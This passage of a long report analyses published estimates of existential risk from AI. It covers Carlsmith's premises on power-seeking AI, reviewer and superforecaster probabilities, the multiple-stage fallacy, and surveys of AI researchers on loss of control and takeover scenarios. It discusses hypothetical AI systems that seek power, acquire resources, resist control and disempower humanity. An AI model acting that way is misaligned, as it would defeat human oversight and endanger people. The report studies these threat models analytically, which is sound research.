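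Carlsmith was uncertain about these numbers. Low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and the central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but published no new figures for the six premises. Shorter timelines can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty that APS systems would arrive by 2070 would raise the original product only to 7.9%. Carlsmith must also have judged at least one later step more likely than before, unless the new total no longer relied on multiplying the premises.

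The original 5% happens to match the rough total that the 2020 medians imply for the three misalignment scenarios, although the 2020 respondents were not estimating risk by a particular date. Both figures leave out war and misuse, and the 5% also leaves out catastrophes from misaligned systems that do not seek power.

### What the reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and make their own estimates for its premises. In its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough subjective probabilities rather than words like "plausible", even for loosely defined claims. Carlsmith published the answers in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and added Eli Lifland's review in 2022 and Ben Levinstein's in 2023, for a total of twelve. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the reviews are better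 evidence of where informed people disagree than of what any wider group believes.

Eleven of the reviewers used Carlsmith's premises:

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
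| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
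| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The twelfth, Nate Soares of MIRI, used fewer steps. He assigned 85% to timelines, 95% to alignment difficulty given timelines, and 95% to existential catastrophe given both, for a total of at least 77%.

The reviewers agreed most on incentives, where everyone but Thorstad answered between 50% and 90%. Nearly all of them also thought permanent disempowerment would probably be a catastrophe. The computer scientist gave a tiny figure, but may have misread the premise. The reviewers disagreed most on alignment difficulty, with answers from 0.1% to 80%, and on disempowerment, with answers from well under 1% to 95%. These premises concern whether developers can make AI systems safe and whether society can recover if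 developers fail.

Estimates for timelines also ranged from 10% to over 99%, but a low estimate here is weaker evidence that the reviewer considers the technology safe, since someone who expects APS systems in 2090 may simply expect the danger to come later. Wallace's total is 2% mainly because of a 10% estimate for timelines. Replacing that estimate with Carlsmith's 65% would raise Wallace's total to about 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's own.

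Kokotajlo and Garfinkel show how ordinary disagreements build up:

| Premise | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 77% | 30% | 2.6 |
| Incentives | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 15% | 5.0 |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Disempowerment | 95% | 30% | 3.2 |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 1.3 |
| Product | 44% | 0.4% | 108 |

Garfinkel expected slower progress, doubted that most goals would lead an AI system to seek power, and thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't. Kokotajlo, whose median date for APS systems was 2030, thought much of the case for optimism rests on warning shots (early failures bad enough to alarm people but small enough to contain) and saw many ways the world might not get useful ones. Adopting only Kokotajlo's figure for alignment difficulty would have raised Garfinkel's total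 to just 2%, so they would have to resolve several separate disagreements before their totals came close.

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and two answers account for most of the difference. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 400 and disempowerment a factor of 80, or 32,000 together. Thorstad wanted a stronger positive argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and was sceptical that humans would lose power permanently. Anyone choosing between the two estimates can focus mainly on those two claims.

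### Superforecasters on the same premises

Few of the reviewers had a public record as forecasters. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, review the report and estimate the same premises. Carlsmith described the results in October 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The post gives no headcount, but labels such as "AI Expert #10" and "Non-expert #8" suggest at least 18 reviewers. They first worked alone and then challenged each other's estimates on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added their own. The final figures are medians of everyone's last forecast as of May 2023:

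| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought the first three steps, taken together, were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They thought it fairly likely that people would have strong reasons to build powerful systems and great difficulty making them safe, but they were much more confident than Carlsmith that the failures would stay small. If the first three steps occur, Carlsmith's figures imply a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and theirs imply 0.5%.

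Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of the original estimate but did not move far towards the superforecasters'. Carlsmith had not found the written arguments very persuasive, and superforecasters have less of a track record on questions about the distant future. Carlsmith also regarded the last premise as largely a question of ethics. That seems right, since skill at predicting elections or wars doesn't help anyone judge how bad a future under AI control would be. But this premise explains only a small part of the gap. If the superforecasters had given it 95%, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 0.5%.

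Their answers to some supplementary questions fit awkwardly with these. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, half of what they gave APS systems. The two definitions differ, so the answers don't contradict each other, although Carlsmith wondered whether the difference justified so large a gap. They also put the risk of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%, supposing that general intelligence arrived by 2070. Some of the distance between that and their 1% must come from the later deadline and the added assumption. (Later forecasting tournaments compared superforecasters with AI experts on a larger scale.)

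### Does multiplying make the risk look too small?

The superforecasters' medians for each step multiply to 0.2%, but their stated total was 1%. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, compared with a stated total of 65%. Both gaps are consistent with the idea that splitting a scenario into steps biases people towards low numbers, which Yudkowsky named the "multiple stage fallacy".

One way to go wrong is to estimate each step without properly supposing that the earlier ones have happened. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, companies and governments handle AI badly, and each of three dangerous steps has a 90% chance. In the other they handle it well, and each step has a 10% chance. Every step then has an overall chance of 50%, and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 is 12.5%. The true probability of all three is:

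(½ × 0.9³) + (½ × 0.1³) = 0.365, or 36.5%

The chain formula gives the same answer if each step's estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Once the first step has happened, the world is probably the badly run one, so the second step has an 82% chance. Once the second has happened too, the third has an 89% chance. A forecaster who gives 50% for all three steps has not updated on the earlier ones.

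People may also shy away from very high probabilities. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't reach a total above 53% with six steps, or above 35% with ten, however strong the evidence. Soares made a related complaint that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. If survival needed six successes and a cautious forecaster gave each of them 80%, the risk of catastrophe would be 74%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but calls that number "much too low". A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post that introduced the report, objected that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high to the commenter.

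A catastrophe can happen even if one of the premises is false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or deploy one that didn't look attractive. Carlsmith accepts this, describes the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases.

Carlsmith's main reply to the other two complaints is that a single overall estimate can also be biased, because it hides how many things have to happen. Someone who gives 30% to "AI takes over by 2070" may never have considered how governments would respond to the first trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. As Carlsmith says, this is weak support, because someone who has spent months thinking in six steps will tend to choose numbers that give a similar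 result.

The results don't show how large the bias is. As in the 2020 survey, medians can't be combined reliably. For the eleven reviewers in the table above, the medians for the six premises multiply to about 8%, but the median total is 2%, a discrepancy in the opposite direction. A better test compares each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. Of the nine reviewers who gave a figure for every premise, only Kokotajlo stated a total far from the product, but the others may have calculated their totals by multiplying. The superforecasters were asked whether their direct estimates differed from their products, and in which direction, but Carlsmith's summary doesn't include their answers.

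The choice of steps can also affect the total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers nearly the same ground as Carlsmith but asks separately whether AI systems will develop misaligned goals and whether systems with such goals will seek power. Forecasters who doubt the second claim could give it a low probability, and might end up with a lower total than they would on Carlsmith's list. Correlation also remains a problem for risk analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) calls methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems the most crucial need for future research.

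### Kilian, Ventura and Bailey's survey

Researchers can also study the parts of a scenario by having many people rate them and then looking for combinations that belong together. *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) did this with 14 aspects of AI development, including speed of takeoff, who builds the first advanced systems, and how strong international governance is. It divided these into 47 possible conditions, though its published table lists 46. Takeoff, for example, could be slow, moderate and uncontrolled, moderate and competitive, or fast. In a fast takeoff, a system improves itself from human level to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days.

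The survey team contacted AI safety groups, leading AI companies, machine learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology, some of them in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through online forums on AI alignment and conferences on existential risk, which brought in some enthusiasts with only basic knowledge. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much harm it would do to society and security. Respondents found the harm more difficult to judge, which may explain the lower number. Those with basic knowledge gave more scattered answers than those who called themselves intermediate or expert.

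| Condition | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate takeoff, uncontrolled | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate takeoff, competitive | 55 | 50 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| One company or government controls advanced AI | 38 | 75 |
| Several leading companies have it | 66 | 56 |
| AI arms race | 67 | 86 |
| Failures are the main risk | 74 | 68 |
| Misuse is the main risk | 62 | 71 |
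| AI systems seek influence or power | 65 | 84 |

Respondents rated a fast takeoff as one of the less likely conditions and the most damaging. They also gave low likelihood scores to a single project controlling advanced AI. Both conditions are part of the "Superintelligence" scenario, which most respondents to the 2020 survey had come to think less likely since joining the field. Influence-seeking received a high score, although Kilian and colleagues had expected a much lower one. This suggests that doubts about a sudden takeover by one system did not extend to misalignment in general.

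Unlike Carlsmith's estimates, these scores are not probabilities, even though they sometimes appear in the paper with a percent sign. The likelihood questionnaire, *Instructions: Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, described the project to respondents as "not about prediction or forecast". Respondents rated each condition independently on a five-point scale, so the scores for alternatives don't have to add up to 100. For example, the scores for the four takeoff speeds add up to 188.

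Kilian and colleagues combined conditions by averaging their likelihood scores in pairs. Human-level AI scored 51 and competitive takeoff scored 55, so the pair got 53. Averaging avoids the shrinking totals that Carlsmith's critics complained about, but the result can't be the chance that both conditions hold, because that chance can't be higher than the chance of the less likely condition, and 53 is higher than 51. If the scores were probabilities and the conditions were independent, the chance of both would be 28%.

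An algorithm then sorted 1,120 of these pairs into four clusters, and the researchers developed each one into a scenario. In "Balancing Act", progress is slow and cyberattacks are the main danger. In "Accelerating Change", several powers compete, and AI advances faster than institutions can adapt. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", a large population of interacting AI systems becomes hard to control. "Emergence", the closest to the classic takeover scenario, has a fast takeoff inside a secretive project during an arms race. It ranked as the least likely and most damaging of the four. The ranking is useful to a planner who wants a varied set of futures to prepare for, but it doesn't show how much less likely "Emergence" is than the others.

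### The age of the estimates

Nobody appears to have repeated any of these exercises in 2025 or 2026. Kilian and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the superforecasters gave their last answers in May 2023. The timeline estimates are probably the most outdated. Aschenbrenner's review gave APS systems a 25% chance of arriving by 2070. By 2024, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Aschenbrenner was arguing in the essay *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence would arrive between 2027 and 2030.

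Updating the timelines alone would not make the estimates agree. Even if both had treated that premise as certain, the product of the superforecasters' estimates would have been under 0.3%, compared with 7.9% for Carlsmith's. They disagreed mainly about what happens after people deploy misaligned systems, and a new survey would have to ask about that again.

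## What machine learning researchers at large answered

Unlike most AI researchers, most respondents to the surveys of 2020 to 2023 either worked on AI safety or had agreed to study an argument about it. Two much larger surveys, in October 2023 and the summer of 2024, went to people who had written AI papers of any kind. In both, researchers were more likely to express concern about false information and harmful uses of AI than about AI systems with the wrong goals. Neither survey asked which catastrophe was most likely, so the results show how common each concern was, not how likely researchers thought each outcome was.

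Katja Grace led the 2023 survey at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, after similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The group looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and offered each $50 to take part. Of these, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. It came out as a preprint in January 2024 and in a journal in October 2025. To keep the survey short, each respondent got a random selection of the questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

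### Eleven scenarios

In one question, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The choices were no concern, a little, substantial and extreme.

| Rank by "extreme" answers | Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| 2 | AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
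| 3 | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| 4 | AI systems worsen economic inequality | 71% |
| 5 | AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| 6 | Biased AI systems make unjust situations worse | over 30% |
| 7 | A powerful AI system with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% |
| 8 | People spend more time with AI and less with each other | over 30% |
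| 9 | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce the human role in decisions | over 30% |
| 11 | Near-full automation makes people struggle to find meaning | over 30% |

The two misalignment scenarios rank seventh and tenth. The paper gives exact shares for only six scenarios, but the preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that six scenarios were each a substantial or extreme concern to more than half of respondents. Five of those are the ones above 70%, so at most one of the misalignment scenarios can have concerned more than half of respondents to that degree.

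Control by authoritarian rulers, which could amount to a human takeover, ranks well above both, as does misuse by dangerous groups. War between states, one of the five scenarios in the 2020 survey of safety researchers, isn't on the list. Respondents could add a scenario, but only 115 did.

Grace and colleagues warn that these ratings can't be read as likelihoods. A scenario may deserve concern because it would be disastrous, because it is probable, or both, and the data don't show which reason a respondent had in mind. Deepfakes were already circulating in 2023, so a respondent could call false information an extreme concern without predicting anything.

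Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that AI will spread false information and puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe at 5%, but thinks the catastrophe would be a thousand times worse. Multiplying probability by harm gives the catastrophe about fifty times as much weight (0.05 × 1,000 = 50, against 0.95). A colleague with the same beliefs who rates scenarios by likelihood alone would put false information far ahead. The survey didn't specify which approach to use, and respondents probably varied in their choice.

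Grace and colleagues suggest that people may have been less concerned about the more extreme scenarios partly because they thought them less likely. They compare the 47% for economic powerlessness with polls of the American public, in which 68% were concerned about "mass unemployment" and 50% about "replacement of jobs". These figures fit the explanation poorly, since mass unemployment sounds worse than replacement of jobs and drew more concern. The polls also surveyed voters rather than researchers.

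### Power-seeking and the alignment problem

About 650 respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was at least 50% for every trait except "take actions to attain power", which Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover depends on.

This result is striking because a single leading system that sought power would have met the question's condition, and most respondents expected other forms of misbehaviour. According to the preprint, 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same of systems often surprising people. A year earlier, the smaller and more safety-minded group surveyed by Kilian and colleagues had given influence-seeking a fairly high likelihood score. Still, the "even chance" answer covered 40% to 60%,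 so a respondent who chose the option below it might have thought the chance of power-seeking was as high as one in three.

Most of the machine learning researchers surveyed considered misalignment at least a moderately important problem. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) quoted a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that an AI system's objective may not match human values and that a capable system will try to survive and acquire resources to achieve it. Russell compares the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, 32% called it moderately important, and 5% said it wasn't a real problem.

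A majority (57%) also thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents split almost evenly on whether it was more valuable to work on now; 31% said more, 30% less and 39% about the same. Respondents could think the problem important and hard without thinking it urgent, which may help explain why the misalignment scenarios ranked low on a list limited to the next thirty years.

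### Three wordings of the extinction question

The survey also asked for probabilities of extinction or something similar. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. The first, which Kauk later put to language models, asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or an equally lasting disempowerment of humanity. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third was the same as the first but added "within the next 100 years". The preprint gives these results:

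| Wording | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| Inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| Inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

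The second wording is narrower than the first. If humanity dies out because it couldn't control advanced AI, then AI advances caused its extinction, but AI advances could also cause extinction through a war or an engineered virus while every AI system did as it was told. The probability of the narrower event therefore can't be higher:

P(extinction through loss of control) ≤ P(extinction through AI advances)

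Each person's answer to the narrower question should be no higher than their answer to the broader one, so the same should be true of the group's mean and median. The survey found the reverse in both years.

No individual contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. Two randomly chosen groups will also differ a little by luck. The size of that luck can be estimated from the standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread around the mean. For 2023, the standard error of the difference between the two means is:

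√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The difference was 3.2 points, or 2.7 standard errors. If the wording had no effect, a gap that large would appear in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the groups were much smaller, and the gap of 4.8 points was only about 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be luck on its own. But luck is a poor explanation for the same pattern appearing in both surveys.

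The doubled median makes the effect of the wording look bigger than it is. People like round numbers, so many of the answers were probably exactly 5% or exactly 10%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more was 47% with the first wording and 51% with the second. That small increase took the share past half, which moved the median from 5% to 10%. The means rose by about a fifth, and they give a better idea of how much the wording mattered.

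The narrower event may have seemed more likely because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" might suggest better translation software, while "inability to control" suggests how a catastrophe could happen. Some respondents may instead have read the second version as a conditional question about whether extinction would follow if humans couldn't control advanced AI. In that case, a higher answer would be coherent. The survey doesn't provide a way to distinguish between these explanations.

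Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair for their purposes, since all three medians are 5% or 10%, enough to show that a typical AI researcher does not regard the risk as negligible. The inconsistency is a bigger problem for ranking scenarios. If the answers were coherent, dividing the second mean by the first would show what share of the extinction risk comes from loss of control. That share could then be compared with the safety researchers' median share for misalignment in 2020, which was 50%. The actual means give 19.4 ÷ 16.2, or 120%, which is meaningless as a share.

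The version of the question with a time limit had a slightly lower mean than the version without one, as it should. Taken at face value, the two means suggest that respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century.

A fourth question, put to nearly everyone, had the same form as Müller and Bostrom's but assumed machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. That was lower than for the first extinction wording, even though this question took the technology for granted and also covered disasters short of extinction. The two results don't strictly conflict, because less capable AI could also cause extinction. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes probably lowered the answers of people who would otherwise have given very high ones.

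### Critics of the survey

Tim van Erven complained that the survey dwelt on extinction without naming a mechanism, which is mostly right about the probability questions. About a quarter of respondents got a version that mentions loss of control, but even that version doesn't describe how events would unfold. The survey's list of eleven scenarios did name mechanisms, but it asked only how concerned respondents were about each one. Asking for the probability of each scenario would have shown which one researchers thought most likely.

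Van Erven also told Scientific American that the questions were vague about what the AI systems could do and when, and that such speculation draws attention away from urgent present-day problems. Grace answered that the various concerns together are a reason for care. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) quotes Grace describing a mechanism in which AI agents develop goals of their own and acquire resources to pursue them. Including that mechanism in the question might have satisfied van Erven, but it would have narrowed the question from all AI catastrophes to takeover.

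Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to answer it. Dietterich objected that some questions assume machines will eventually outperform people at everything, and wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead of quick guesses. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were indeed only 69% as likely to take part as the average recipient. But this hardly affected the results, since 59% of these researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

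A more serious worry is that people who fear AI are more willing to fill in surveys about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection as one likely reason the Harvard audience's mean answer was as high as 50.5%.

Grace's *FAQ*, which appeared on the AI Impacts blog on 31 October 2025, is largely a reply to this concern. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end. Suppose that the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all, and that so were the 5% who skipped the extinction question. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. Most importantly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5% too. (Those who had thought about it a lot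 gave 9%.)

That is good evidence that the 5% did not come from people already very worried about AI, though it supports the median more strongly than the mean. Grace also concedes a limitation that matters more for scenarios. The question combines extinction and disempowerment, which may bring different causes to mind. Some respondents' comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, so Grace suspects that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability.

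### The forecast for mathematics

Some of the panel's other forecasts are easier to test than its estimates of extinction, which nobody can check yet. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. One was to take a list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solve one of them without further human input. The preprint reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that AI will be able to do this within 27 years, or by about 2050. The equivalent forecast for proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals was 22 years.

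Progress in mathematics came quickly after the survey. Grace and colleagues note in the journal version that the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2024. By November 2026, Constantin was reporting that AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Some of these may not have been good enough for a top journal. But under the survey's definition, a task was feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to, so the estimate of 22 years looks much too long.

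An event given a 50% chance by a certain date may well happen sooner, and out of 39 such forecasts a few should come true early. Fast progress in mathematics also doesn't show that respondents underestimated the danger, because a researcher can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right about whether it will be safe. But the panel's long timelines offer little reassurance, because they weren't even consistent with one another. The panel gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of every occupation being automated at 2116.

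AI Impacts ran a newer survey in 2024, which would show how far opinions have moved. Grace wrote in July 2025, in a reply to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that the results would be out soon, and the *FAQ* repeated this in October. The results do not seem to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 answers remain the latest in the series.

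### An open question

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) object, in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), that the AI Impacts survey treated its respondents as having privileged knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about risk. Their own survey, open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, let researchers name their own worries in response to an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

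The UCL team sent its survey to 99,516 authors of AI papers posted online since 2020, including social scientists who study AI and scientists who only apply it. The final dataset has 4,260 people. The response rate is given as 4% in Grace's *FAQ* and 7.6% in the UCL paper. Both are correct, because the higher figure counts everyone who started the survey and the lower one only those whose answers the team used. Both are also well below the 15% for AI Impacts. The UCL team didn't pay participants, and Grace notes that it doesn't report efforts to measure whether people who didn't respond had different views.

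The team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about fifty categories, allowing up to three for each answer. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, lists the results. These are the categories that bear on catastrophe, with a few others for comparison:

| Category | What it covers | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by members of the public or criminals | 10.6% |
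| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Replacement of human labour | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values or under control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | Control of AI by a few dominant actors | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
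| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |
| Geopolitics | International competition or conflict | 0.2% |

Existential risk ranks sixteenth, with about 126 answers. The largest category is only three times as big, so no single worry dominates. Very few respondents named conflict between states, although some whose answers were classed as malicious use may have had it in mind. One respondent in that category mentioned armed forces and said they weren't worried about a rogue superintelligence.

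As in the 2020 survey, the ranking depends on how finely the list divides misalignment. A fear of losing control of AI might have been counted under alignment and control, existential risk or disempowerment. Together these come to at most 8.4%, close to misinformation and not far behind malicious use. The combined share could be as low as 4.0%, the size of the largest of the three, because the same answers may appear in more than one of them. Many answers did get more than one category, since the shares for all the categories add up to about 137%. Including the categories for advanced AI and for unspecified safety worries would raise the maximum from 8.4% to 12%.

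Karanam combines several categories of harmful and careless use, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But the headline figure for existential risk covers only one category, though Karanam adds that a larger group was worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

The categories also have blurry boundaries. The sample answer for "misuse" warns of a powerful tool in the wrong hands, which sounds like malicious use. Another answer, that artificial general intelligence is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", was filed under "safety" but could as easily have been filed under existential risk. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the results. None of this would make existential risk a leading worry, but small differences in rank don't mean much.

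### What a first-named worry shows

The UCL figure of 3.4% is the share of researchers who named existential risk, while the AI Impacts median of 5% is a probability of extinction. So comparing them can't show that the two surveys roughly agree or that worry has fallen, though news readers could easily draw either conclusion. If a hundred researchers each saw a 5% chance of extinction but worried most about misinformation, 0% would name existential risk in the UCL survey and the AI Impacts median would be 5%.

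The question asks for one worry, so the answers don't show a respondent's second or third. They also separate likelihood from severity no better than the concern ratings do. A person may worry most about a harm they can see at work, or one they feel partly responsible for, and still believe a less familiar danger is bigger. About 5% answered "hype", for example, which might well be the main worry of someone whose employer has just bought a chatbot.

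The UCL survey's answers show which dangers researchers think of without a prompt, whereas a list can produce concern about dangers they had hardly considered. Some of the people who called a misaligned system a substantial concern in 2023 may never have thought of it before they saw the option. The UCL survey is good evidence that existential risk does not preoccupy most AI researchers, although press coverage sometimes suggests that it does.

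Every worry shrinks when the list disappears, and some shrink far more than others:

| Worry | AI Impacts list, 2023: substantial or extreme concern | UCL blank box, 2024: named as the main worry |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 86% | 8.8% |
| Manipulation | 79% | 1.9% |
| Dangerous groups or malicious use | 73% | 10.6% |
| Economic inequality | 71% | 3.8% |
| Economic powerlessness or loss of jobs | 47% | 7.1% |
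| AI systems with the wrong goals | over 30% | 4.0% to 8.4% |

The rows match only loosely, and the samples differ. But most of the fall comes from the change in question format, because respondents could express substantial concern about all eleven scenarios in 2023 and had to choose one main worry in 2024. Anyone who takes the 3.4% as evidence that the AI Impacts results were inflated would have to conclude the same about false information, which fell from 86% to 8.8%.

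The order is more informative. Manipulation of public opinion came second on the list, but hardly anyone mentioned it in the blank box, perhaps because people who had it in mind wrote about misinformation. In the written answers, malicious use ranked above false information and jobs ranked above inequality, the reverse of their order on the list. Misalignment did reasonably well, coming ahead of inequality and jobs if all three of its categories are counted in full.

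UCL's respondents also ticked possible harms on a fixed list borrowed from a survey of the British public. They most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the blank box, where they wrote their own answers, privacy got only 4.0%. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between samples can't explain the gap.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. A question about one worry doesn't support that conclusion, because a respondent who names deepfakes may still think superintelligence is possible. A 2022 survey of computational linguists, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked something closer to that question. In it, 36% of the 327 participants agreed that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an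 all-out nuclear war. The same researchers might still have written about misinformation if asked an open-ended question.

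## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked specialists in AI risk for a probability for each kind of catastrophe, which neither of the large surveys of AI authors produced. Saeri, Graham, Noetel, Slattery, Thompson and colleagues published the results in June 2026, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The specialists gave dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons the highest probabilities of causing a catastrophe within five years, about 20% each, and gave misalignment about 17%. These probabilities are hard to compare with estimates of existential risk, because much smaller disasters counted as catastrophes and several of the 24 categories overlap.

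The study used the Delphi method, in which an anonymous panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see each other's answers and reasons and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the repeated rounds let people who misread a definition correct their answers.

### Who rated which risks

To qualify as an expert, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most of the panel had both. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on another expert's recommendation, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. It also recruited through professional networks and a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Depending on how the team counted completion, these last two channels supplied between 51 and 109 of the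 272 panellists. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have made the panel more worried than experts in general.

The panellists came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at leading AI companies. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people (79%) finished all three.

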